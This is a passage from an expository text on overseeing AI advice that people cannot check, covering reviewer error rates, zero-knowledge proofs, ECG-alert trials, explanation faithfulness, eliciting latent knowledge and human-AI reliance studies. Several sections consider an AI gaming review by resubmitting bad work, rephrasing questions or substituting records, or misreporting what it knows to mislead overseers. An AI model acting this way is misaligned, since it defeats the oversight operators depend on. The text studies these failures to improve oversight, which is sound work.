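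Nobody has measured these error rates in people. In the paper's simulations, a second language model played the reviewer. It carried out no prescribed checks and applied no threshold, so the results do not test the guarantees. They do show what can happen when a reviewer questions an AI about matters the reviewer may be unable to check. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. On the same exam, a stronger pair did better, with Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 73% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 37% of its wrong ones.

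Resubmission is another weakness. If the AI corrects a conflict the organiser found, the new schedule is a new claim and needs a new review. Each review may accept a bad schedule up to 5% of the time, so an AI that submits twenty bad schedules in turn could have up to a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. An organisation that lets its AI try again has to limit the number of attempts or raise the threshold each time.

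### Watching a procedure and testing a claim

Many AI systems explain how they reached their advice, listing the sources they consulted and the points they verified. The AI may not have done what the explanation describes, so reading it does not check the work, though it can feel that way. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, an explanation may help the reviewer decide what to check next, but it adds no evidence.

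In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how these accounts affect AI overseers, language models that check another AI's work. Each overseer saw a request for a restaurant that met several criteria, a list of candidates, some customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. The recommended restaurant either met every criterion or broke exactly one, and when it broke one, a review shown to the overseer revealed the problem. The researchers generated the account from a template, varying it from nothing to an eight-step report stating that the assistant had re-examined the criterion in question. For the bad recommendations, this claim was false. Everything else stayed the same, so the account could change an overseer's verdict but gave it no information about the restaurants.

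The researchers collected 4,551 judgements from five models acting as overseers. The overseers rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations however long the account was, although the researchers had reason to fear that a thorough-sounding account would make them miss errors. With longer accounts, the overseers also rejected more of the good recommendations. When the reviews did not name the restaurant, wrongful rejections rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the longest. For one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, they rose from 58% to 96%, and the model was almost as confident in these mistakes as in its correct acceptances. The increase was much smaller for two Claude Opus models.

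The overseers had become more suspicious but no better at telling good recommendations from bad, and their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Chen and colleagues calculate that a detailed account is worthwhile only if missing an error is about fifteen times as harmful as rejecting correct work. Even this estimate of its benefit is based on about four errors that overseers missed without one.

Naming the restaurant in each review helped. Without the names, overseers attributed about 60% of their wrongful rejections to not knowing which restaurant a review was about. With the names, this complaint disappeared, and Qwen's rate of wrongful rejections under the longest account fell from 96% to 65%. The names let the overseer check statements against the evidence, whereas another paragraph about diligence only adds a statement to check. Even with the names, three of the five models still rejected more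 good recommendations as the account grew longer. They often counted a criterion as failed when no review confirmed it.

None of the overseers in this experiment were people, and human reviewers might react to a long account in the opposite way. The overseers could also always see the review that exposed the error. Operators whose AI uses hidden evidence usually can't see what would expose an error, so the high detection rate is no reason to expect them to catch the same errors.

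### Evidence the verifier may not see

A random check requires someone to open a record, and when the records are confidential, opening even one may not be allowed. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes an AI that reads an employee's medical records and drafts an assessment of whether the employee is "fit to work at heights". A physician reviews the draft. The employer needs to know that the conclusion is sound, but has no right to see the records behind it.

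Cryptographers call a proof zero knowledge if it convinces the verifier of a claim and teaches them nothing else. In the test with the two balls, for example, the colour-blind friend learns that the balls differ, but not which one is red. He knew in every round whether he had swapped the balls, so he knew the right answer and could have written out the whole conversation himself. The formal definition relies on the same idea, that a conversation cannot have revealed a secret if the verifier could have produced a convincing copy of it without the prover.

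Zero-knowledge proofs exist for any claim that a computer could check quickly if it had the secret data. For example, a company could prove that a confidential list of salaries adds up to its published total. Fitness for work is not such a claim, because checking it requires a physician's judgement. Claims about a proposed drug can also require more than a computer check. A prospective partner wants to know that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests, but the company that designed it wants to keep its structure secret. The partner needs a sample to run the tests, and analysing the sample would reveal the structure.

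Chiesa and colleagues prove that no general method can keep the secret in such cases. Suppose there are a vast number of possible molecules, and nobody can predict a test result without running the test. A cheating company picks any molecule, invents passing results for it, and then does exactly what an honest company would do with genuine results, so the partner receives the same messages in both cases. Only a test of that molecule would expose the fraud, and the partner can't order one without knowing which molecule it is. A procedure that reliably catches the cheat must therefore also reveal the honest company's molecule to the partner.

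The result holds even if the partner is allowed to spend far longer on the check than the original tests took. It also holds for a weaker kind of secrecy, in which the partner can learn something about the molecule but not enough to identify it. Using debate does not avoid the result either.

The proof rules out a method that works for every claim of this kind, but particular claims may still allow a private check. It assumes that test results are independent and random, whereas similar molecules often behave alike, so a partner might learn something useful from tests on a related molecule that is not secret.

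### Signed answers

The difficulty disappears if whoever supplies the outside judgement also signs it. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In the fitness case, the physician signs each medical question together with its answer. The employer can then verify that an answer is genuine without asking the physician.

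Handing over the signed answers would still expose the records, because the questions contain medical details. The AI therefore keeps them and gives the employer a zero-knowledge proof that it holds questions and answers with valid signatures from the physician, and that the published rules for fitness, applied to those answers, lead to the stated conclusion. Checking signatures and applying rules are ordinary computations, so the impossibility result no longer rules out a proof. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every claim of this type and that the employer's check stays quick even when the AI's computation is long. Hash functions turn data of any length into a short code, and the method's security depends on the standard assumption that finding two inputs with the same code is practically impossible.

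In a simple case, the physician could sign the conclusion, as doctors already sign medical certificates. Signed answers are more useful when a conclusion combines the judgements of several doctors and laboratories with a long calculation by the AI, and nobody has checked the whole. Each signer vouches only for their own answers, and the proof covers the calculation. If a clinic's AI advises against a drug because of another patient's confidential file, the clinic could receive such a proof, with that patient's doctor as the signer.

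The employer has to trust the signer to give only genuine answers and to keep the signing key safe, as Chiesa and colleagues assume. The signer also sees the questions, which reveal the confidential data, so the employee has to trust the signer to keep them private. A signature shows who gave an answer but not whether it is right, and a careless or bribed physician's signatures are as valid as anyone else's.

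The published rules also need care. The AI proves only that some set of medical records supports its conclusion, so the rules should also require evidence that the records are complete and belong to this employee. Otherwise, the AI could use a healthier colleague's file or leave out last month's seizure. The clinic could prevent this by signing the complete file, but then everyone has to trust the clinic too. The rules should also specify which questions the AI asks, so that it cannot keep rephrasing one until the physician gives a convenient answer. They also contain a value judgement about how much risk of a fall is acceptable, which the employer and the employee can at least see and dispute because the rules are public.

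### Showing the secret to a court

Another legal way to check a claim without making the evidence public is to show the evidence to a judge or regulator. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a dispute over confidential evidence in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and said it had given certain data about her equal weight. It refused to say more, arguing that the rest was a trade secret.

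The score she received indicated very good credit, although she had actually been assessed as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court handling her case saw this as a clear sign that the company's information was false. But she could not prove it without seeing what the company was withholding.

The Court of Justice held that a person in her position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so sending her a complex formula or describing every step in detail is not enough. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

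A company that considers part of this information a trade secret must give that part to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national laws, such as one in Austria, that deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Unlike a cryptographic proof, a court can decide whether something really is a trade secret, notice that a good score does not fit a refusal, and ask for more information. But the customer has to trust the court's reading of material she may never see, much as the employer has to trust the physician. The legal route is also slow. An Austrian court found in her favour in October 2019, the European ruling followed in February 2025, and the Vienna court still had to apply it. The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help someone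 affected by a decision that a person made on an AI's advice.

A zero-knowledge proof could have settled much sooner whether the score she received was the one that the company's system had calculated from her data, because that question is about an ordinary computation, with no physician or laboratory involved. Chiesa and colleagues cite earlier work on zero-knowledge proofs that a private model produced a given output, including for large language models. If Dun & Bradstreet had committed to a fixed formula and a fixed set of data, it could have proved where the score came from without revealing the formula. The proof would not have shown her which of her data led to the refusal, which she needed to know to contest it.

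## When the evidence has no form a person can read

When a program responds to a pattern in an X-ray that no radiologist can see, more access, more time, a debate, or a spot check does not help. People can still test whether the pattern predicts what it is supposed to predict. Medical researchers have run large trials of this approach, and they have also found that images can contain a lot of information that nobody asked a program to look for.

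### Race in an X-ray

Radiologists tend to assume that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image-recognition models to predict race from images of patients who had reported their race as Asian, Black or white. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model rates a random patient from a racial group as more likely to belong to it than a random patient from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On chest X-rays the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99, and they stayed above 0.9 on image collections not used in training.

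The researchers then tried to find out what the models were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and build together gave 0.65. The researchers also tested bone density, which differs on average between the groups. After they flattened the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows up, a model still had an AUC of 0.96 for Black patients.

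Damaging the images did not isolate the feature either. One filter removed everything but fine texture. The radiologists on the team could not recognise the resulting pictures as X-rays, yet the models still identified race well. In most cases the models did about as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They did better than chance even at a resolution of four pixels by four.

The researchers did not ask radiologists to guess, so the claim that experts cannot do this rests on the profession's beliefs about itself. Also, a model trained on data in which disease was equally common in each group had an AUC of only 0.75, which fits badly with the other results. Illness may explain more than the other tests suggest, or the model may have had fewer images to learn from.

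*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* gives further grounds for doubt. Its models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but they predicted race less well, and worse still at other institutions. Their predictions of race seemed to rely on other known differences between the groups of patients. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a mixture of such differences could partly explain their result. This changes little for an operator, who cannot read the evidence whether it is a single unknown feature or a mixture that nobody can identify.

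Researchers can train a model to recognise race in X-rays, but a model trained to find pneumonia does not necessarily use race. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which chest X-ray programs wrongly classed Black patients and women as healthy more often than white patients and men. They suspect that the programs' ability to recognise race contributes to such errors, but their experiments did not test this. The Dutch tax authorities could have told reviewers that their algorithm used nationality, but nobody can identify what in an X-ray reveals race, so developers cannot remove it.

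A hospital can instead compare the program's error rates across groups of patients. Suppose a program misses 8% of collapsed lungs in white patients and 14% in Black patients. The hospital knows that the program serves Black patients worse, even if nobody learns which pixels are responsible. Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits, which require hospitals to record patients' race alongside the images. Leaving race out of the data would make the problem harder to find without removing it.

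An audit can detect only the differences that someone thought to look for. It also describes groups of patients, so a physician cannot use it to determine whether race affected the reading of one X-ray. The difficulty extends beyond images. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Any nurse can read a pulse or a temperature, but the ward staff may all miss the pattern across many such readings.

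### Weak hearts in normal-looking recordings

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity for about ten seconds through electrodes on the skin. To see how well the heart pumps, doctors use an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs more. The scan measures the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat. A low ejection fraction is treatable but often goes unnoticed, and doctors do not expect to find it in an ECG. Lapid quotes Pierre Elias of Columbia University on detecting structural heart disease in general from an ECG: "We were all taught in medical school that you can't".

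Programs learned to detect structural heart disease from ECGs by training on pairs of ECGs and heart scans. Because the scans showed which patients had the disease, nobody had to know what to look for in the ECG. EchoNext, which Elias's team developed, learned from more than 1.2 million such pairs, according to Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*. NewYork-Presbyterian describes a comparison in which 13 cardiologists judged from ECGs whether patients had structural heart disease. They were right 64% of the time on their own and 69% with the program's help. The program alone was right 77% of the time.

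Accuracy on stored recordings does not show that an alert will change anyone's care. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the EAGLE trial, which tested this in American primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 120 care teams either to receive the program's results or to work as usual. The teams treated 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure who had an ECG for ordinary reasons. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, clinicians received an email about a positive result that suggested considering a heart scan, then a reminder if they neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for not ordering it.

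Within 90 days, clinicians had newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients in the alert group and 1.6% in the other group. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial of 13,631 patients in a Taiwanese hospital, all cared for by non-cardiologists. The figures were 1.5% and 1.1% within 30 days.

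Both trials also classified the ECGs of patients whose doctors received no alert, so it is possible to compare flagged patients with and without one:

| Patients the program flagged | US, no alert | US, alert | Taiwan, no alert | Taiwan, alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a heart scan | 38.1% | 49.6% | 42.5% | 36.7% |
| Received a new diagnosis | 14.5% | 19.5% | 8.9% | 13.0% |
| Diagnoses per 100 scans | about 38 | about 39 | 20 | 34 |

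The American figures in the last row assume that every diagnosis came from a scan. If so, American clinicians found more cases because they scanned more of the flagged patients. In Taiwan, doctors who received alerts ordered no more scans than those who didn't, but a larger share of their scans revealed a case. This is puzzling because the program had flagged every patient in the comparison. Tsai and colleagues noticed afterwards that doctors who received alerts consulted a cardiologist for 29.3% of flagged patients, compared with 23.5% for the other doctors. The cardiologists may have been better at choosing whom to scan.

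Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined these two trials with a smaller one among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. Screening raised the number of new diagnoses by about 36%, or one extra case for every 204 people screened. They rate the certainty of this result as high in their text but low in their table, which gives good reasons for the low rating. Clinicians knew which patients had alerts, and the trials used different follow-up periods. The Nigerian trial also added a digital stethoscope.

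The benefit to patients is less clear. In Taiwan, 4.3% of patients in the alert group died within 30 days, compared with 4.5% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, point out that neither of the two larger trials was designed to detect such a benefit. The review *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* likewise finds earlier diagnosis in the trials but no improvement in deaths, hospital admissions for heart failure or the start of treatment. A heart scan can confirm the program's finding without showing that the patient benefited from it.

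An accurate alert is also useless if nobody sees it. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 British general practices that were given a stethoscope that records a simple ECG and heart sounds with 109 practices that had none. Diagnoses of heart failure did not increase. Clinicians used the device for 12,725 examinations in practices with about 700,000 registered patients. *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* (Medcalf) reports that some practices used it less over time because it added steps to the appointment and did not connect well with their record systems. Patients examined with it had nearly twice as many diagnoses of heart failure as those who were not, but clinicians may have used it when they already suspected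 a problem.

### Turning a pattern into a prediction

The heart programs make predictions that an ordinary test can check. A cardiologist cannot evaluate the statement "this recording contains a worrying pattern", so the program instead predicts that "a scan this month will show an ejection fraction of 50% or less". The scan measures the heart directly, and its result does not depend on the program. The program has to make its prediction before the scan, and somebody has to record how often such predictions come true.

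This also makes the advice less risky to follow. Suppose that a missed case is 20 times as bad as the burden of a scan. If a scan always prevents the miss, it is worthwhile when the probability of a low ejection fraction exceeds 1/20, or 5%. In Taiwan, 34% of the scans that followed an alert found one, which is a strong reason to order a scan. It would be a poor reason to start long-term treatment for heart failure, because about two in three of those patients would be taking drugs for a condition they did not have.

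The same arrangement limits the damage from an AI whose values differ from the operator's. If the program gives too much weight to missed disease, it will cause unnecessary scans, and the operator will see this in the growing number of normal results. For the old bridge, the equivalent of a heart scan might be an engineer's ultrasonic inspection of the weld that the AI flagged as dangerous.

A record of confirmed alerts still leaves out the cases that the program missed. Tsai and colleagues report that in earlier testing their program caught 72.4% of patients with a low ejection fraction and correctly cleared 89.1% of the rest. If 30 patients in 1,000 have the condition, the program will flag about 22 of them and miss about 8, and it will also flag about 106 people who don't have it. Doctors who scan only flagged patients will find all the false alarms but none of the misses. They could scan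 some of the other 872 patients at random, but a hundred such scans would find only about one missed case, so estimating the miss rate reliably takes many scans or a long time.

A normal scan does not always mean that the program detected nothing, either. *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (2019) followed people whose hearts were pumping normally. Those the program had flagged were about four times as likely to develop a weak heart later as those it had not, so some of its apparent false alarms were early warnings. The researchers could show this because they compared flagged and unflagged people over the same period. If a developer answered every normal scan with "wait a few years", no one could refute the program's prediction, so the prediction needs both a test and a deadline.

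Sometimes no test can confirm a warning in time. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) studied a program that warned doctors when a hospital patient was at high risk of dying. If the doctors respond well and the patient lives, nobody can tell whether the warning was right. The researchers therefore tested the effect of sending warnings in a randomised trial of 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. Flagged patients also got more intensive care when their doctors received the warnings.

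That trial is the best evidence so far that people can gain from advice based on evidence they cannot read, though the statistical margin is thin and the researchers could not fully explain how the alerts reduced deaths. The result justifies a hospital in using the program and a physician in taking its alerts seriously, but it does not show whether the alert for a particular patient is correct.

A program that has done well in one place may also do worse in another. Bollmann and colleagues describe researchers who wanted to compare 51 published ECG programs for detecting weak hearts but could obtain only four. Those four did less well in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A hospital that adopts such a program needs to repeat the confirming scans on its own patients and compare the results by group, for the same reason that the X-ray programs need an audit.

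### What explanations add

Many operators would prefer an explanation to a track record. For images, developers often provide a saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affect the program's output. The map does not show which feature of those parts matters. A bright patch over the heart could reflect its size, its outline or a texture that no one can see.

Gichoya and colleagues tested the maps for their X-ray models by covering the regions the maps had marked. The models' AUC fell, so those regions contained something the models used. But the AUC stayed at 0.67 or higher, well above chance, so a doctor who trusted the maps to show everything the models used would have been mistaken.

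An explanation is plausible if it convinces the people who read it, and faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. For example, a language model asked to justify a heart alert might write that one part of the heartbeat is slightly too wide. A cardiologist could find this sensible even if the width had no effect on the alert. Researchers can test the explanation by editing the recording to make the width normal and running the program again. If the alert persists, the explanation was at best incomplete. Such tests are imperfect, because an edited recording or a partly covered X-ray is unlike the training data, and the program may respond to the editing itself.

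An explanation can accurately describe how an AI reached a wrong answer, such as by mistaking a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray for a sign of disease. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) conclude that neither an understandable system nor an account of its reasoning is enough to improve decisions. They argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They use this to explain why so many experiments have found that people given AI explanations do no better than the person or the AI alone.

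Finding the way out of a maze may take several minutes, but anyone can check a highlighted route in seconds by following it with a finger. A coloured patch on an X-ray can't be checked this way. Fok and Weld believe that most tasks are more like the X-ray, so no method of explanation would make the answer easy to verify.

They also distinguish two ways to judge whether someone relied on an AI appropriately: by outcome (whether the AI was right in that case) or by strategy (whether relying on it made sense given what the person could know). When people can't read the evidence, it is only fair to judge an operator by strategy. For example, a doctor who orders a scan after an alert has acted sensibly even if the scan is normal.

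Some evidence counts against a strict reading of Fok and Weld. The display that showed helicopter pilots the constraints on their route helped them find a good path of their own, which goes beyond verifying the system's. The child-protection score in Allegheny County seems to have helped by drawing workers' attention to matters it did not cover. A saliency map can also help developers. If it highlights the label in the corner of every X-ray, they have good reason to withdraw the program without checking any diagnoses.

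These examples mostly concern evidence that people could read once it was pointed out. The heart trials support Fok and Weld when the evidence is a pattern nobody can see. The EAGLE alert included a brief description of the algorithm, a phone number and a suggestion to consider a scan. Clinicians made more diagnoses because they could act on the suggestion, whether or not they understood the program.

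An operator may, however, want to know more than whether the answer is right. If a program gives a false reason for suspecting a weak heart and the doctor orders a scan, the scan will still show whether the heart is weak, but not whether the patient's race influenced the alert or whether the AI was pursuing some aim of its own. An unfaithful explanation is worse than none for those questions, because it would hide what the operator is trying to discover.

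### Asking a model what it knows

A confirming test works only if it is harder to fool than the operator. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers cases where the instruments may be compromised. In its main example, an AI controls the security of a vault that contains a diamond, and a model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. To predict that picture correctly, the model may need to represent the tampering internally. Information that a model has and uses but does not state is called latent knowledge.

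The obvious approach is to train the model to answer questions. People watch many recordings, write down whether the diamond is still there, and reward the model for giving the same answers. Two different methods would earn that reward. The model could put its internal information about the vault into words, or it could predict what a person watching the camera would believe and answer with that. The answers are identical as long as the camera is reliable. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the first method answers "gone" and the second answers "still there".

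No amount of such training separates the two methods, because they differ only in cases where the people supplying the answers would be wrong. If the training data includes such mistakes, training favours a model that predicts human beliefs over one that truthfully reports what it knows. Suppose people label 10,000 recordings and tampering has fooled them in 20. The truthful model will match 99.8% of the labels, while the other will match all of them. Developers face a related problem when they train an AI on ratings from people who saw only part of what it did.

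Christiano and colleagues test each possible remedy by looking for a situation in which it would fail. Developers could give the people who label the recordings more cameras and AI assistants to help them catch more tampering. But the model could learn to predict what these better-informed people would believe, and still mislead them about anything the cameras failed to show. Developers could also favour simpler ways of answering, in the hope that imitating a person is complicated. But translating the model's concepts into human ones might be even more complicated, especially if the model describes the world in terms people have never used.

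This standard is demanding, since a method can fail in an imagined worst case and still work in most real ones. Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge* summarizes a talk in which Christiano discusses easier cases, where there is little doubt about what the model knows or how to put it into words. Christiano argues that success in those cases alone would achieve much of what is needed to make powerful AI safe to use.

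Researchers have tried to read such knowledge from a model's internal activity. To test their methods, they need a model that gives false answers to questions whose true answers the researchers know. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), researchers trained language models on 12 sets of questions to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained linear probes, simple formulas that classify a statement as true or false using a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model.

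The probes usually indicated the right answer even when the model was giving Bob's wrong one, especially probes of the network's middle layers. The best method compared the model's internal activity when a question was paired with one answer and with the opposite answer. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the AUC were 0.95 in truthful contexts and 0.50 for the model's answers in untruthful ones, the probe would reach about 0.90. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, the method recovered 75% of the gap. The 75% figure matters more to an operator, who needs help with questions that people cannot answer.

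The experiment is still easier than the vault problem. The models had learned to give correct answers in one context and wrong answers in another, so the correct answers were probably easy to recover from them. More importantly, the true answers were also what a well-informed person would believe. The probes could distinguish the truth from Bob's errors, but the test could not show whether they had found what the model knew or what it expected a competent human to think.

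Heart recordings would allow a sharper test. Bollmann and colleagues describe models that first learn from large numbers of ECGs with no diagnosis attached. Researchers trained one of them on about 800,000 such recordings, then trained it to recognise an ejection fraction below 35%, as measured by heart imaging. It reached an AUC of 0.949 on patients from outside the original data, compared with 0.894 for a version without the first stage. The model had evidently learned something relevant to the heart's pumping from the unlabelled recordings.

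Researchers could take a model at the end of that first stage and train a probe on cardiologists' judgements of the ECGs, including their mistakes. They would then compare the probe's outputs with heart scans that neither the cardiologists nor the model had seen. If the probe agreed with the scans where the cardiologists had been wrong, it would have recovered knowledge they lacked, but if it repeated their mistakes, it would have learned to predict human beliefs. A vault where every camera may be compromised has no equivalent of the heart scan, so a probe result indicating that the diamond is gone is a reason to send someone to look.

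## What people do with advice they cannot check

When there is no time to send someone to look, the operator has to decide how much weight to give a warning they cannot confirm. Organisations often rely on the operator as a safeguard to follow good advice and reject bad advice, but doing this well requires allowing for evidence the operator has not seen. Experiments suggest that people are poor at this, and that different groups make different mistakes.

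### Counting the same evidence twice

A second opinion is most useful when it draws on different evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one alone puts the probability of disease at about 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are unrelated, the probability rises to 83%. But if the AI only repeats what the doctor has already read in a laboratory report, the probability stays at about 6.5%.

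An operator who cannot see the AI's evidence may not know how much of it is new to them. Suppose that old bridges have a 1% risk of collapse in a given week, and that an inspection report on one of them mentions a crack. Such reports are three times as common for bridges about to collapse as for sound ones, so the operator raises the odds of collapse from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%. The AI has read the same report and its gauges show nothing informative, so it also puts the risk at 3%. The operator treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence and triples the odds again, to 9:99, or about 8%. This is above the 5% threshold, so the operator closes a bridge that, by their own values, should stay open.

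Counting a reassuring report twice can hide a danger. If the risk before the report was 15% and the report halves the odds, the correct estimate is about 8%. An operator who halves the odds twice gets about 4% and leaves the bridge open. The AI could prevent both mistakes by reporting only what its gauges add to the inspection report, which in these examples is nothing.

Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI advice into the value of the new information it brings and the loss from using it badly. Advice makes decisions worse when the loss exceeds the value. In their main model, a person estimates a quantity from several readings and then receives the AI's estimate, which draws partly on the same readings. The person knows how accurate the AI is but treats all its evidence as new.

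The table below applies their formulas to an operator who has ten readings and shares with the AI general knowledge worth another ten readings. The figures are average squared errors, scaled so that the operator's error without the AI is 100.

| Readings behind the AI's estimate | Operator uses it perfectly | Operator treats it all as new | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, of which the operator has 4 | 99 | 106 | 133 |
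| 10, of which the operator has 6 | 89 | 93 | 100 |
| 15, of which the operator has 9 | 79 | 87 | 80 |

When the AI has only five readings, using its estimate well would reduce the operator's error by about 1, but double counting adds about 7, so the operator does better without the estimate. When each has ten readings, the assisted operator does better than either alone. When the AI has fifteen, it does better alone than the assisted operator, although an operator who used the estimate perfectly would still do slightly better than the AI.

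Amin and colleagues prove that advice always helps a person who makes this mistake if they already have less than half of the AI's evidence. If they have more than half, a weak AI makes their decisions worse. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training AI to predict what people miss, and teaching people to recognise shared evidence. They also conclude that as AI improves, it will eventually do better without such a person. But that comparison is only about accuracy. It assumes an honest AI and leaves out the benefit of having a person who can stop an AI that has other goals.

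### Too little weight on accurate predictions

People can also give an AI's predictions too little weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid American adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and also saw the probability that each statement was true according to GPT-4o, which had no internet access. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities and explained to participants what that meant.

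In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own research helped. But when the AI was confident, they would have done better to follow it.

The researchers used these results to design several ways of dividing the work, and tested them on new participants:

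| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| People, with the estimates reduced to three levels (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| The AI always | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, and people otherwise, without its estimates | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, and people otherwise, with its estimates | 74.9% |

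The AI counted as confident, and decided the case itself, when its estimate was below roughly a third or above roughly two-thirds. Showing people its estimates in the remaining cases raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The AI was unsure in those cases, so its estimates contained little that people could use.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, people responded weakly to the AI mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found themselves. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1 points. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided, but this seems to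 have had little effect on accuracy. The researchers had not planned the analysis of overconfidence, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

Radiologists seem to make a different mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and two co-authors had professional radiologists assess cases with and without an AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the AI much too little weight, although they did not overrate their own judgement. In some cases they did better without its prediction. Amin and colleagues also cite this experiment as evidence that people treat an AI's evidence as separate from their own when the two overlap. A person can therefore underrate an AI in general and still count some of its evidence twice.

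Agarwal and colleagues compare the two groups by estimating the weight each gave to the AI and to its own evidence. A perfect reasoner with two independent sources would give each source a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI 0.26 and their own evidence 0.87, while the fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and their own evidence 1.6. Suppose the odds are even at the start. If a person's own evidence is evenly balanced and the AI reports 90%, these weights would lead a radiologist to 64% and a fact-checker to 85%. If the AI reports 50% and the person's own evidence points to 80%, the radiologist would arrive at 77% and the fact-checker at 90%.

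One possible explanation is that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also used different tasks and different AIs. If it is right, radiologists would benefit from seeing the AI's track record, and the fact-checkers from seeing their own.

AI has improved greatly since the 2024 fact-checking experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search gets 86.4% of the statements right, and that figure is too low, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database. If people responded to GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's, they would be right 83% of the time, so leaving every decision to them would lower accuracy. The best way to divide the decisions between people and the AI would still leave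 people about 14% of the statements, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%.

These results fit a wider pattern. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 articles in which people assisted by an algorithm did better than both the algorithm and unassisted people in only 16. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks. Both comparisons are demanding, because a person can improve with an AI's help and still do worse than the AI, as the fact-checkers did.

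An operator who doubts the AI's goals has another reason to hesitate before letting it decide the cases where it is confident. An AI whose goal was to get a bridge closed could report a 95% risk, and no person would review the case.

### Showing people what the advice leaves out

Overreliance means following an AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Telling people to trust the AI more may reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, and telling them to trust it less may do the reverse. To reduce both, people need some way to recognise when the AI is likely to fail.

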